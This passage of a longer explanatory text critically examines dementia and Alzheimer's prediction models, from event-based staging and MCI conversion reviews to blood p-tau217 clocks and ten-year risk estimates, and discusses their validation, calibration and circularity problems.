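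Flexible classifiers can memorise their training data, so researchers usually cross-validate them. They split the participants into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. This shows whether the model has memorised individuals, but not whether it relies on patterns specific to the cohort, because all ten parts come from the same clinics, scanners and diagnosticians.

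Disease progression models try to work out the order in which markers become abnormal, and then how far along that order a person is. The simplest is the event-based model. For each marker, it estimates how likely a given reading would be if the marker were still normal and if it had already become abnormal. Suppose Anna's readings have these likelihoods:

| Marker | If abnormal | If normal |
|---|---|---|
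| Amyloid | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hippocampal volume | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Memory score | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the order is amyloid, then shrinkage, then memory, Anna could be at any of four stages, from stage 0 (no events) to stage 3 (all three). For each stage, the model multiplies the "abnormal" likelihoods of the events that have happened by the "normal" likelihoods of those that have not. Stage 2, for example, gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. Stages 0, 1 and 3 give 0.028, 0.252 and 0.162. If all four stages were equally likely beforehand, the chance that Anna is at stage 0 is 3%, stage 1 is 31%, stage 2 is 46% and stage 3 is 20%.

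The same sums can be used to estimate the order. The four products add up to 0.82, but only 0.22 with the order reversed, so Anna's data favour the first order by nearly four to one. The model combines this evidence across everyone in the cohort and looks for the order that fits best. Its great attraction is that it needs only one visit per person.

SuStaIn (Subtype and Stage Inference) does not assume that markers become abnormal in the same order in everyone. It identifies groups of people with different sequences, and estimates both Anna's group and her stage within it. This suits a disease in which tau appears in different places in different people. SuStaIn also allows markers to worsen gradually instead of switching from normal to abnormal. However, neither model gives a date. Stage 2 might last one year or eight, and researchers need repeated measurements to find out, whether they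 use them to link stages to later diagnoses or to build a biomarker clock.

### What 62 studies add up to

The April 2025 review by Vermeulen and colleagues is the fullest assessment of models for people with MCI. From 12,774 search results, they kept 62 studies of models that combined at least two kinds of data, such as scans and test scores.

| Type of study | Number | AUC or C-index |
|---|---|---|
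| Built a model and tested it internally | 47 | 0.71–0.98 |
| Built a model and validated it externally | 11 | 0.58–0.92 |
| Validated an existing model externally | 4 | 0.74–0.87 |

(The 0.58 comes from the review's text. The lowest value in its table of individual models is 0.61.)

These ranges probably overstate the models' performance somewhat. Where a study tried several models or horizons, the reviewers recorded the best result, and they left out studies in which combining sources had not improved on a single source. They also defined external validation broadly. In seven of the 11 studies that built and validated a model, researchers trained it to tell people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people in ADNI, then tested it on people with MCI, also in ADNI. The diagnostic group was new, but the same project had assessed everyone using the same procedures.

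The other four studies tested their models on a different cohort. Three reported AUCs of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.76. The fourth, a Swedish study from 2012 with 83 MCI patients in its test set, reported 0.92. It is therefore more realistic to expect an AUC in the mid-0.70s from a model in a new clinic than the 0.9 that many development studies report.

By the reviewers' count, 55 of the 62 studies forecast only two or three years ahead, and the longest forecast covered eight years. People who develop dementia within two years often have clear symptoms already, so success over that period is weak evidence that a model can forecast ten years ahead.

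Only nine of the 62 studies reported any measure of calibration. Seven showed a calibration curve, which their authors judged to be good, and two gave a single summary number. For the other 53, a doctor can't tell whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

Vermeulen and colleagues assessed each study with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction research, and rated the analysis in all 62 at high risk of bias. The most frequent problem was having too few converters for the number of variables tried. Under PROBAST, a study should have at least 20 people with the outcome per candidate predictor. A study of 400 people with MCI, 40% of whom convert, has 160 converters, enough for eight candidates. One study had more than 1.8 million, most of them tiny volumes of an MRI scan. With that many candidates, some will separate converters from non-converters by luck, and the model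 will perform better on the data used to build it than on other data.

Researchers also often kept only participants with complete records or follow-up. People who drop out of dementia studies tend to be sicker, so this can remove the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. ADNI adds to the problem because 87% of its participants are white, 85% have higher education, and it excluded people with certain other illnesses that can lead to dementia.

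More complicated methods did not produce better forecasts. Of the 62 models, 41 used machine learning, but the reviewers saw no advantage over regression. They cite one comparison in which researchers ran both kinds of model on the same patients and found negligible differences in discrimination and calibration. No combination of data sources stood out either.

*Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* (Xia, Duffner and colleagues, 2025), a second review, covers 138 studies with a wider range of aims and shows much the same pattern. Two thirds of the studies used ADNI, and about one in ten validated a model externally. Of the 11 that reported an AUC for both the original and the external data, eight had a lower AUC on the external data. Only five studies tried to predict decline in people who had noticed memory problems but still had normal test results.

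### When the predictor helps to define the outcome

Many of the models in the 2025 review use MMSE or CDR scores to predict a diagnosis that depends on those same scores, such as an MMSE score between 20 and 26.

The AUC of a model that includes the MMSE partly reflects how close people already were to the study's cutoff for dementia. Suppose two people with MCI each lose one MMSE point a year. One starts at 27 and enters the dementia range after a year, while the other starts at 29 and enters it after three. The model will correctly rank the first person as more likely to convert within two years, although both are declining at the same speed.

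That information is still useful, since someone closer to the diagnostic threshold will receive the diagnosis sooner. But the model may do worse in a clinic that uses a different threshold, and its AUC will overstate how much it has captured about the disease. The model with the highest AUC in the review, 0.98 over two years, had cognitive scores among its predictors, and its dementia criteria included an MMSE score below 27. The circularity could explain some of that result, though the review doesn't show how much.

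A clinician's knowledge of earlier results can have a similar effect. Vermeulen and colleagues often could not tell whether the clinicians who made the final diagnosis had seen the predictor results. A doctor who knows that a patient's hippocampus is small may be more likely to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, which would make hippocampal volume look like a better predictor than it is.

The problem is most obvious when the predictor and the outcome come from the same visit. Senra, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting diagnostic conversion from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease*, followed 320 ADNI participants for three years. Their strongest predictor was the CDR Sum of Boxes, which adds up the grades for the six areas of the CDR. But their equation pairs each visit's diagnosis with the score from the same visit, and ADNI clinicians make the diagnosis using the available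 medical data. The result shows that a severity rating agrees with a dementia diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that the rating can forecast one.

Researchers can avoid most of this by testing a model without the scores that define the outcome, or by using a marker that the diagnosing clinicians have not seen. The problem, along with poor reporting and small samples, led Xia and colleagues to leave 79 models out of their list of good performers.

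### One set of models in France and Australia

The Amsterdam models avoid circularity in their blood markers because the clinicians made each follow-up diagnosis without knowing the blood results. This blinding didn't cover the MMSE score, which the models also use. Honey and colleagues built the models from 253 people with MCI, 99 of whom developed dementia, and then applied them unchanged to two other cohorts.

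MEMENTO follows patients from 26 memory clinics in France. The Australian Imaging, Biomarker and Lifestyle study (AIBL) recruited volunteers from the general population, and the test used those with MCI. All the models include age, sex and MMSE score, and the table lists the blood markers each one adds.

| | Amsterdam | MEMENTO | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with MCI | 253 | 782 | 265 |
| Median age | 66 | 73 | 76 |
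| Men | 65% | 44% | 53% |
| Median MMSE | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| Median follow-up, years | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Developed any dementia | 39% | 17% | 42% |
| C-index: GFAP, any dementia | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| C-index: GFAP and p-tau181, Alzheimer's dementia | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| C-index: p-tau217, any dementia | 0.75 | not tested | 0.54 |

The models were better at picking out who would develop dementia in the French cohort, MEMENTO, than in the country where they were developed, but in the Australian cohort, AIBL, they did little better than chance. The predicted risks matched the outcomes in MEMENTO but were sometimes too high and sometimes too low in AIBL.

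Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between AIBL's C-index of 0.56 and 0.77. The Amsterdam C-index of 0.69 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, based on 99 conversions. AIBL had 112 conversions, so its interval should be about as wide, which would put its upper end well below 0.77.

Differences in the blood tests don't fit the pattern either. The laboratories used the same type of GFAP kit in both validation cohorts. For p-tau181, only the French samples departed from the original method, because they were serum instead of plasma, yet the French result was better. Honey and colleagues also rescaled each marker within each cohort, so readings that were all 20% too high at one laboratory would not have affected the ranking.

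Age could have contributed to the gap. The Amsterdam model lowers a patient's estimated risk by 3% for each extra year of age. That may suit a clinic where many patients are in their sixties and abnormal markers at that age indicate an aggressive disease, but among people in their late seventies it could rank older patients too low. However, MEMENTO's patients were seven years older than Amsterdam's and only three years younger than AIBL's, so age alone can hardly explain a gap this large.

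Honey and colleagues' main explanation is recruitment. Memory clinic patients have already noticed a problem and been referred, whereas volunteers from the population have a wider mix of illnesses that affect cognition. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully fit the conversion rates. If the difference were simply that clinic patients are at higher risk, AIBL should have had the lowest rate, but it had the highest. Other types of dementia don't explain the result either, since 104 of the 112 AIBL participants who converted were diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia.

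The variety of patients within each cohort may matter more than the average risk. Ranking patients is easier when they range from people with trivial problems to people on the edge of dementia than when they are all similar. MEMENTO counted anyone with a CDR of 0.5 as having MCI, which can include very slight impairment. This might explain why the models did better there than in the clinic where they were developed. AIBL applied formal MCI criteria and assessed people only every 18 months, which also blurs the order in which they converted. These explanations are guesses based on the published description. Testing the age, sex and MMSE part of the model separately in AIBL would help show whether the blood markers or the other predictors had failed.

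Even in Amsterdam, the individual forecasts were weaker than the C-index suggests. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for dementia, 0 for no dementia). Lower is better, and giving everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25. At five years, the GFAP model scored 0.221 and the model without blood markers scored 0.231. At one year both scored 0.031, which looks excellent only because so few people develop dementia that soon. If 3% did, giving everyone a 3% risk would score 0.029. Honey and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the model can make accurate individual predictions for up to five years, which seems too favourable for the later years.

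They also tried to build models for 314 people who had memory complaints but normal test results. Only 20 of them developed dementia over a median of four years, too few to produce individual forecasts.

### Four questions in the general population

A much cheaper approach is to ask a few questions. The Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch population study, produced a model of ten-year dementia risk that needs only a person's age and whether they have had a stroke, have memory complaints, or need help with finances or medication:

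L = 0.0897 × (age − 71.2) + 0.601 × stroke + 0.268 × memory complaint + 0.380 × needs help

Risk = 1 − exp(−0.0614 × exp(L))

Each of the last three items counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Anna's risk is 5.4% at 70, with no problems, and 9.0% at 73, with a memory complaint. Her risk was 20% or more within only three years under the Amsterdam model. That doesn't contradict the 9.0%, because the Rotterdam formula applies to 73-year-olds with a memory complaint, most of whom have nothing seriously wrong, while the Amsterdam model applies to people whom specialists have already diagnosed with MCI.

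The fourth question is partly circular as well. Someone who can no longer manage their own money may already meet the definition of dementia.

*Dementia risk prediction in the general population* (Frentz, Marcolini and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on 10,007 people aged 65 or over in LifeLines, a population study in the north of the Netherlands. The C-index was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.70), compared with 0.78 in the Rotterdam data. The interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. The C-index was slightly higher, at 0.67, for dementia reported by a follow-up an average of 3.3 years later.

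The predicted risks averaged 6.3%, which implies about 630 cases, but only 36 people reported having developed dementia. Most of that gap probably comes from how the study tested the formula rather than from the formula itself. LifeLines participants report their own dementia in a questionnaire, and people with dementia often stop filling in questionnaires. Only 1,861 people had data from the follow-up at about nine years, so for most participants the study compared a ten-year risk with a few years of observation.

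The researchers also had to replace one of the four questions. LifeLines had no question about help with finances or medication, so they used one about whether people found it difficult to follow health advice. People can have that difficulty and still manage their finances without trouble. The participants were also mostly close in age (mean 69.7 years, standard deviation 4.4), so age, the model's main predictor, was less useful for distinguishing those who would develop dementia from those who would not.

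We can therefore conclude little from the LifeLines result about whether the Rotterdam model works. The result does show that an external validation can easily be uninformative, even with 10,000 participants, when the cohort has few recorded dementia cases and does not measure the same things as the original study.

### What do expensive data add?

In the general population, age accounts for much of a model's predictive accuracy. The Rotterdam researchers began with 11 routine variables, including blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, education and a parent's dementia. Cutting these to the final four left the C-index at 0.79 in that analysis. Frentz and colleagues note that models with scans, detailed cognitive tests or blood markers predict more accurately than those with routine information alone, but are too expensive for most primary care.

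Simple information predicts dementia less well in a memory clinic, because everyone there already has a complaint and ages vary less. In an Amsterdam clinic, age, sex and MMSE score gave a C-index of only 0.62. Adding GFAP raised it to 0.69, and adding a panel of four blood markers raised it to 0.71. In the 197 patients with a p-tau217 result, adding that marker alone raised the C-index by 0.12, to 0.75. Earlier models from the same clinic reached 0.69 to 0.72 using spinal fluid, hippocampal volume or both, so a blood sample may predict dementia about as well as a lumbar puncture or an MRI scan.

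The figures for the four questions (0.79) and the p-tau217 test (0.75) can't be compared directly. The questions were tested on a whole population that included both healthy 65-year-olds and frail people of 90. The blood test was tested on people who all had the same diagnosis, and who are therefore much harder to rank. A fair comparison would use both on the same people.

A model that ranks patients by risk more accurately may also fail to improve doctors' own predictions. Vermeulen and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians used a prediction model as a decision aid, and their overall accuracy in predicting outcomes did not change over an average follow-up of 1.7 years.

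### A 2026 model that looks for risk in healthy people

In November 2026, a team led from Stanford University reported that brain scans could reveal a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease in people whose memory was still normal. The team used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen while a person lies still. Researchers treat two brain regions as connected if their signals rise and fall together. The scans covered 100 regions, or 4,950 possible pairs.

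The team trained its model on 110 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 180 "SuperAgers", people aged at least 75 whose memory was better than that of the average middle-aged adult (Dolan, 2026, *Brain wiring patterns of SuperAgers may help flag Alzheimer's risk*). It used SuperAgers to avoid the usual comparison group of ordinary healthy older people, some of whom have silent disease.

*Functional Connectome of Superagers Reveals Early Markers of Resilience and Vulnerability*, a preprint by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, describes a model that classified 80% of people correctly in parts of the data held back from training. Calling everyone a SuperAger would have been right 62% of the time. The model classified 71% correctly in 143 people from ADNI. An abstract of the preprint gives an AUC of 0.85 for the original group, which does not mean 85% accuracy.

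These figures measure how well a scan distinguishes people with exceptional memory from people who already have Alzheimer's disease, not how well it forecasts dementia. A short memory test could make the same distinction more cheaply. The design resembles that of the seven ADNI studies that trained models on people with dementia and healthy people, then tested them on people with MCI. Five of those studies reported AUCs for predicting conversion, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, so a model that separates the two extremes well may not do well with the people in between.

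The team then applied the finished model to 818 people without cognitive impairment in the original databases and 497 in the replication group. Those whose connections looked more like those of the Alzheimer's patients had memory scores similar to the others' at first, but later tended to decline faster, accumulate amyloid faster and progress more often to MCI or dementia. According to Afshar (2026), in *Brain scans may help spot Alzheimer's risk before memory loss begins*, the follow-up data covered five to 15 years, much longer than in most studies of MCI.

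The pattern is less likely to be a fluke because it appeared in two sets of healthy people. But a real difference between groups can still be too small to guide one person's decisions. A useful forecast would need to include the risk of conversion for a given score over a given number of years, and researchers would then have to check its calibration in people outside these research cohorts.

It is also unclear what the scan detects. Dolan reports that people with more Alzheimer's-like scores had more apathy, more depressive symptoms and more difficulty with everyday tasks, and that their brains looked older than their age. The score was related to the amount of amyloid, although this may partly reflect how advanced the disease was. Its relationship with tau was weak or absent. A neuroscientist quoted by Afshar thinks the scan adds information beyond amyloid and tau, but it might instead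 measure general ill health, which also predicts decline. Researchers could test whether the scan adds enough to justify an hour of scanner time by comparing forecasts based on age, a memory test and blood p-tau217, with and without the scan, in the same healthy people.

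## Can a blood test say when symptoms will start?

Most of the models in the previous section estimate whether someone will develop dementia within a few years. A biomarker clock instead predicts the age at which symptoms will begin, based on the estimated number of years since a marker became abnormal. In February 2026, Petersen and colleagues published clocks that need only one blood sample, along with a web page that gives an expected onset age for any age and p-tau217 level.

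### From amyloid scans to blood

The first clocks used amyloid PET. Scanning the same people every year from the first plaques to the first symptoms could take 20 years. But once amyloid starts to build up, it follows much the same curve in most people, so researchers can join short stretches of follow-up from many people into one long curve. Petersen and colleagues trace this approach to work by Villemagne and colleagues in 2011. In 2021 Schindler and colleagues, from the St. Louis group that built the blood clock, used an amyloid clock to predict when symptoms would begin in the common, late-life form of the disease. They found that older people developed symptoms at a lower amyloid burden.

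PET scans are expensive and hard to get, and the amyloid they measure levels off around the time symptoms start. An older blood test measures the ratio of two forms of amyloid, but this ratio is even less useful for tracking progression because it drops early and then barely changes. P-tau217 keeps rising through the preclinical stage and into the early symptomatic stage, so its level can still indicate how far along someone is in the disease.

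### From a level to a number of years

The main test in the study measures %p-tau217, which is the concentration of p-tau217 as a percentage of the concentration of the unphosphorylated form. Petersen and colleagues count a result above 4.06% as positive. That level corresponds to 20 on the Centiloid scale for amyloid scans, on which young healthy people average 0 and people with typical mild Alzheimer's dementia average 100.

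The clocks use repeated samples from 258 people in the Knight cohort and 345 in ADNI. The median time between a participant's first and last samples was 6.5 years in Knight and 4.5 years in ADNI. For each person, the researchers estimated the yearly change in %p-tau217 and its level halfway through follow-up. Combining these estimates across people gives a typical yearly rise, r(x), at each level x.

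If the level rises by r(x) points a year, it takes 1/r(x) years to rise by one point. Adding up these times from the threshold to a person's measured level gives the years since positivity:

Years since positivity = ∫ du / r(u), from u = 4.06 to u = x

Here is the sum for a measured level of 7.06%, with invented rates:

| %p-tau217 | Rise per year | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| 4.06 to 5.06 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
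| 5.06 to 6.06 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 6.06 to 7.06 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The total is 8.5 years. One of the real Knight clocks gives 8.8 years for the same level, 7.06%, so an 80-year-old with that result would have become positive at about age 71.2.

The last step is a regression of age at onset on estimated age at positivity, using people who developed symptoms during the study. For the same Knight clock, Petersen and colleagues report:

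Age at onset = 37.41 + 0.61 × age at positivity

This puts the 80-year-old's onset at 80.8, less than a year away.

The clock assumes that everyone's p-tau217 rises along the same curve. If someone's has risen at half the typical speed, the climb from 4.06% to 7.06% took 17.6 years, so the clock dates the start of positivity almost nine years too late.

The researchers built each clock in two ways. TIRA (Temporal Integration of Rate Accumulation) fits a smooth curve to the yearly rates and adds up the time between levels, as in the table. SILA (Sampled Iterative Local Approximation) estimates the rate at evenly spaced levels and moves forward in small steps. For example, if the level is 4.06% and rising by 0.25 points a year, a one-year step takes it to 4.31%. The next step uses the rate at 4.31%, and the process repeats until it produces a full curve of level against time. The two methods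 would agree if they used identical rates and very small steps, but in practice they smooth the data differently.

The choice of method mattered little in the Knight cohort but a good deal in ADNI. Among the ADNI participants who later developed symptoms, the median estimated age at positivity was 67.5 with TIRA (20 people) and 73.7 with SILA (22 people), although the two groups must have been almost the same people.

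Neither method works at every level. Petersen and colleagues restricted the clocks to values between 1.06% and 10.45%, where they could estimate the yearly rise reasonably well. Below that range, the TIRA times in ADNI became highly unstable, and above it there were few data. Someone with a result of 12% is probably at very high risk, but the clocks can't estimate when symptoms will start.

### How closely the dates fit

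The researchers first checked the clocks against people whose blood test changed from negative to positive during the study. With TIRA, the estimated age at positivity accounted for 73% of the variance in the observed age in the Knight cohort and 82% in ADNI. With SILA, the figures were 51% and 80%.

Predicting symptoms was harder. The regressions include only people who developed lasting symptoms of Alzheimer's disease during the study, after their estimated age at positivity (about 60 people in the Knight cohort and about 20 in ADNI). In the table, P is the estimated age at positivity. The last column gives the median error from ignoring the blood test and predicting the average onset age for everyone. It is a rough calculation from the published regression results, assuming that onset ages follow a bell-shaped curve.

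| Cohort and method | People | Predicted age at onset | R² | Median error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, TIRA | 59 | 37.41 + 0.61P | 0.599 | 4.6 years |
| Knight, SILA | 61 | 35.29 + 0.64P | 0.612 | 4.5 years |
| ADNI, TIRA | 20 | 54.21 + 0.39P | 0.337 | 3.8 years |
| ADNI, SILA | 22 | 41.25 + 0.54P | 0.470 | 3.6 years |

The clocks had median errors of 3.0 to 3.5 years in the cohort used to build them. They were therefore more accurate than predicting the average by about one to one and a half years in the Knight cohort, and by less than a year in ADNI.

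The models remained similarly accurate when tested on the other cohort. Models built from Knight data had a median error of 3.0 to 3.2 years in ADNI, and models built from ADNI data had a median error of 3.6 to 3.7 years in the Knight cohort. This is better evidence than most dementia models have, although the ADNI test included only about 20 people with symptoms.

### One study, two answers

Petersen and colleagues also fitted Cox models, which include people who stayed well. The two kinds of model give very different waiting times in the same cohort with the same clock:

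| Age at positivity | Years to symptoms, regression | Median years to symptoms, Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14.0 | 20.5 |
| 80 | 6.2 | 11.4 |

Most of the difference probably comes from who is in each analysis. Imagine ten people who all become positive at 60, in a study that ends when they are 80. Five develop symptoms, at 68, 71, 74, 77 and 80, and the other five are still well. On average, the five with symptoms developed them at 74, or 14 years after becoming positive. But it took 20 years for half of the group to develop symptoms. A regression fitted only to the five with symptoms would give 14 years, while a survival model fitted to all ten would give something close to 20.

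Suppose a blood test at 72 indicates that Anna, the patient from the first section, became positive at 67. The regression predicts symptoms at about 78. A straight line between the two Cox results published in the same paper gives a wait of about 17 years, so symptoms at about 84. The second estimate is only an illustration, because the Cox results need not fall on a straight line. Anna could plan for six more healthy years or for twelve, depending on which result her doctor used. In the imagined record, her symptoms appeared at 73, five years earlier than the regression predicted. Given the scatter around the Knight regression, about one forecast in four would be off by five years or more.

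The Cox model is better suited to someone who is well today, because it doesn't assume that symptoms will appear before the study ends. But it may be too optimistic, because everyone in the main analysis was unimpaired when they joined. Someone who became positive at 60 and developed symptoms at 68, for example, could not have joined at 72. The published methods describe no adjustment for people who joined after becoming positive. If there was none, the Cox waiting times are too long, and the best estimate may lie between the two models' results.

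The regression also doesn't account for whether a person is still well. According to the clock, three people aged 70, 80 and 90 who all have a result of 7.06% became positive 8.8 years ago. The regression predicts that their symptoms start at 74.7, 80.8 and 86.9, so a 90-year-old who is still well should already have been impaired for three years.

### Why older people seem to have less time

Both models show a shorter time from positivity to symptoms in people who become positive later in life. In the Knight regression, each extra year of age at positivity shortens this time by 0.39 years. Petersen and colleagues think other brain diseases are a likely reason, and the autopsy studies support this. An 80-year-old who has just become positive may already have Lewy bodies or damaged blood vessels, so less Alzheimer's pathology is enough to cause symptoms.

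Some of the effect could still be an artefact. Errors in the estimated age at positivity flatten the regression line, which makes the wait for symptoms look shorter at older ages. People in their eighties who would have taken 15 years to develop symptoms also often die first, so researchers mostly observe the quick cases. The earlier amyloid finding makes estimation error less likely to explain the whole effect, because it compares amyloid levels at onset and doesn't depend on estimating when people became positive. Older people probably do develop symptoms sooner after becoming positive, but how much sooner is uncertain.

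Two trial volunteers of different ages can have the same blood result but very different chances of developing symptoms within three to five years. Petersen and colleagues recommend that trial designers work out separate p-tau217 cut-offs for each age group.

### How much of the fit comes from age?

The regression relates one age to another, which can make a weak predictor look strong. The estimated age at positivity is a person's age at the blood test minus the clock's estimate of the years since positivity. The age at onset is the age at the blood test plus the wait for symptoms. Someone tested at 82 will tend to have higher values for both than someone tested at 65, even if the blood test contains no information about the wait.

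An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that ages at the test have a standard deviation of 6 years, clock readings one of 4 years and waits one of 3 years, and that all three are unrelated. The clock is then useless. The variances are 36, 16 and 9, and the correlation between age at positivity and age at onset comes entirely from the shared age:

R² = 36² / [(36 + 16) × (36 + 9)] = 0.55

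A useless clock would therefore have an R² close to the best in the study. Age at the test alone would have a higher R², 36/45 or 0.80, because subtracting a random clock reading only adds noise. The regression line would have a slope of 36/52, or 0.69, so the wait would appear to shrink with age even though it doesn't.

Comparing the blood test with a model that predicts onset from age alone would show how much the test adds. Petersen and colleagues tested sex, education and APOE ε4 as additional predictors, but their published tables don't include a model with age alone.

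The published summary figures allow a rough estimate of how well age at entry alone predicts onset age in ADNI. People who developed symptoms had a median of 10.1 years of clinical follow-up, and their onset ages had a standard deviation of about 5.6 years. If onsets were spread evenly over ten years of follow-up, the time from entry to onset would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 years. Age at entry would then explain about 1 − (2.9/5.6)², or 73%, of the variance in onset age, compared with 34% and 47% for the clocks. This assumes that the time to onset is unrelated to age at entry, so the real figure could be quite different. But the estimate is high enough that the published R² values can't be taken as evidence that the blood test predicts timing. Anyone with access to the ADNI records could settle the question with a single regression.

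The same problem affects the check on people who changed from negative to positive, which also compares two ages. It undermines a comparison with inherited Alzheimer's disease too. Petersen and colleagues note that their R² values are similar to the 0.384 for a parent's age at onset, but a parent's age at onset isn't calculated from the child's current age.

Results for other blood tests, all from ADNI, are also hard to interpret:

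| Blood test | R² with TIRA | R² with SILA |
|---|---|---|
| C2N %p-tau217 (main test) | 0.337 | 0.470 |
| Lumipulse p-tau217/Aβ42 | 0.276 | 0.584 |
| Lumipulse p-tau217 | 0.239 | 0.450 |
| C2N p-tau217 | 0.084 | 0.301 |
| ALZpath p-tau217 | 0.082 | 0.258 |
| Janssen p-tau217 | 0.041 | 0.211 |

An R² of 0.041 is weak support for Petersen and colleagues' view that these results suggest the approach generalises across tests. The weaker tests may be worse at measuring the disease. But a clock with widely scattered readings would also have a low R², because the scatter obscures the shared age. In the invented example, raising the standard deviation of the readings from 4 years to 10 cuts R² from 0.55 to 0.21. Greater scatter could also be why TIRA, which gave longer times than SILA in ADNI, did worse with every test.

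The clock's fit also depends on who counts as having developed symptoms. An earlier conference abstract on the same clock, by Petersen, Milà‐Alomà and colleagues (2025), *Predicting onset of Alzheimer disease symptoms with a plasma %p‐tau217 clock*, counted any rise in CDR above 0 as onset. R² was 0.397 in ADNI and 0.151 in the Knight cohort, compared with 0.599 in the final paper. The final version required symptoms typical of Alzheimer's disease that began after estimated positivity. This is medically reasonable, because impairment before positivity probably has another cause. But it also means that the clock's own estimate partly determines which cases count, and excluding everyone whose symptoms came "too early" automatically improves the fit. A doctor using the clock on a healthy person can't know in advance whether that person's first symptoms will qualify.

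A different kind of cohort also gives a weaker result. *Modelling the temporal evolution of plasma p-tau217, amyloid PET, tau PET* compares the timing of p-tau217 changes with the timing of decline on a word-learning test. P-tau217 accounted for 64% of the variability in ADNI, where many participants have Alzheimer's disease, but only 16% in a population-based sample.

### What the reviewers objected to

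Nature Medicine published the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. Neither reviewer asked for a model that used age alone, but they raised several related problems.

One reviewer argued that the analyses showed associations rather than predictions, because the researchers had related the clock to outcomes in the same people. The reviewer said a real test would train the model in one cohort and apply it to the other. The researchers replied that they had done this, and they changed some of the wording. This answers the reviewer's objection, but it doesn't address the shared age, which would carry over from one cohort to the other. The test also still included only people who went on to develop symptoms.

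The other reviewer pointed out that the Cox models treat the estimated age at positivity as exact, which can make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers acknowledged this in their methods but did not correct for it. The six-year gap between the TIRA and SILA medians in ADNI suggests the uncertainty is large.

The same reviewer objected that the study left out people who had died before developing symptoms or had dropped out, and people who were already impaired when they joined. In response, the researchers added a warning about deaths and dropouts, and pointed to an extra analysis that included people with impairment at the start. They wrote that discrimination "actually improves" in this analysis. That is true of the Knight cohort, where the C-index rose from about 0.79 to about 0.82. In ADNI it fell, from 0.73 to 0.67 with TIRA and from 0.75 to 0.71 with SILA. Nor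 can adding people who were already impaired make up for those who died. (Deaths cause more trouble the further ahead a forecast looks, as the next section explains.)

The reviewer and the researchers also disagreed about what the clock predicts. The reviewer noted that a CDR above 0 marks the first time someone crosses a diagnostic threshold, and that symptoms could have started years earlier. The researchers answered that most participants had yearly assessments, so a delay of many years was unlikely. At the reviewer's suggestion, they also tried a continuous score from several cognitive tests in ADNI, counting a fall below a cut-off as impairment. Again, people who became positive later had a shorter wait before impairment. This is useful support, but the researchers left the analysis out of the paper.

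The reviewer's most practical concern was that noise in the blood test most affects the estimated dates of people who have only just crossed the threshold, the group that prevention researchers most want to find. With the invented rates in the first table, a measurement error of 0.5 points would shift the estimated date by two years near the threshold but by only one year near 7%. The researchers replied that the models performed well over much of the range seen in the preclinical stage. They accepted that an error of three to four years limits the clock's use for individual decisions, and in the paper they discourage people from using it to look up their own date.

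### The ten-year risk study of July 2026

A study that doesn't predict a start date for symptoms gives better evidence that p-tau217 contains information beyond age. In *Prognostic Value of Blood-Based P-Tau217 Levels for Progression to Cognitive Impairment*, published in JAMA in July 2026, Rachel Buckley and colleagues pooled six cohorts from North America, Japan and Australia, with 2,684 people who had no cognitive impairment when they gave blood. *Blood Test May Predict Future Risk of Cognitive Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* (Baranwal, 2026) gives a median age of 69.6 and a median follow-up of 5.4 years, with a maximum of 13.5. During follow-up, 478 people developed MCI or dementia, or had a CDR of at least 0.5 at two visits in a row.

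Each standard deviation increase in p-tau217 was associated with a 38% higher rate of progression, or 32% after the researchers also adjusted for amyloid scans. The conference abstract accompanying the Alzheimer's Association's *Blood Test May Help Predict Risk of Cognitive Decline Due to Alzheimer's* (2026) describes Cox models that adjust for age, sex, education and APOE ε4, so the association can't simply reflect older people having both higher p-tau217 and a higher risk. The effect is moderate, though. Someone with p-tau217 2.5 standard deviations above average would progress at about 2.2 times the average person's rate.

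Absolute risks are easier to use than a predicted date of onset. According to Baranwal, people with high levels (1.1 to 2.4 standard deviations above average) had a 24% risk of impairment within five years, and those with very high levels (more than 2.5) had a 38% risk. Even in the highest group, most people would be unimpaired after five years.

The figure in the headlines was a 78% ten-year risk for the highest group. It is much less reliable than the five-year figure because half of the participants were followed for 5.4 years or less, and Mass General Brigham's *Blood-Based Test Can Predict Risk of Developing Symptoms of Alzheimer's* notes that the data were much sparser at ten years.

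The estimate also changed considerably between versions of the analysis. In the abstract, which covers 2,705 people and 518 cases of progression, the highest group had a risk of 35% at five years and 63% at ten. The final version included almost the same number of people, but the five-year risk was three percentage points higher and the ten-year risk was 15 points higher. The abstract's ten-year risk for people with high levels was 39%, which is lower than the 45% in the Alzheimer's Association's press release for people only slightly above average.

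The two final figures also imply that risk accelerates sharply. Out of 100 people with very high levels, 38 would develop impairment in the first five years and 40 of the remaining 62 in the next five, so the five-year risk rises from 38% to 65%. If the risk had stayed the same, the ten-year figure would have been about 62% instead of 78%. Some acceleration is plausible because the disease progresses during those years, but the estimate of its size depends on the minority of participants with the longest follow-up. The study also did not adjust for death as a competing risk, and this omission would tend to make the ten-year figure too high for the older participants.

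A smaller Canadian study also had a shorter average follow-up than its title suggests. *Plasma p-tau217 identifies cognitively normal older adults who will develop cognitive impairment* (2025) refers to a "10-year window" in its full title, but its 215 participants were followed for an average of 5.65 years after the blood test, and some for only one year.

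## Why is a forecast harder to check the further ahead it looks?

To directly check a ten-year forecast such as the one from the p-tau217 study, researchers would have to follow everyone for ten years. In that time some participants leave, die or start treatment, and clinics may change how they diagnose dementia.

### Waiting for enough people to convert

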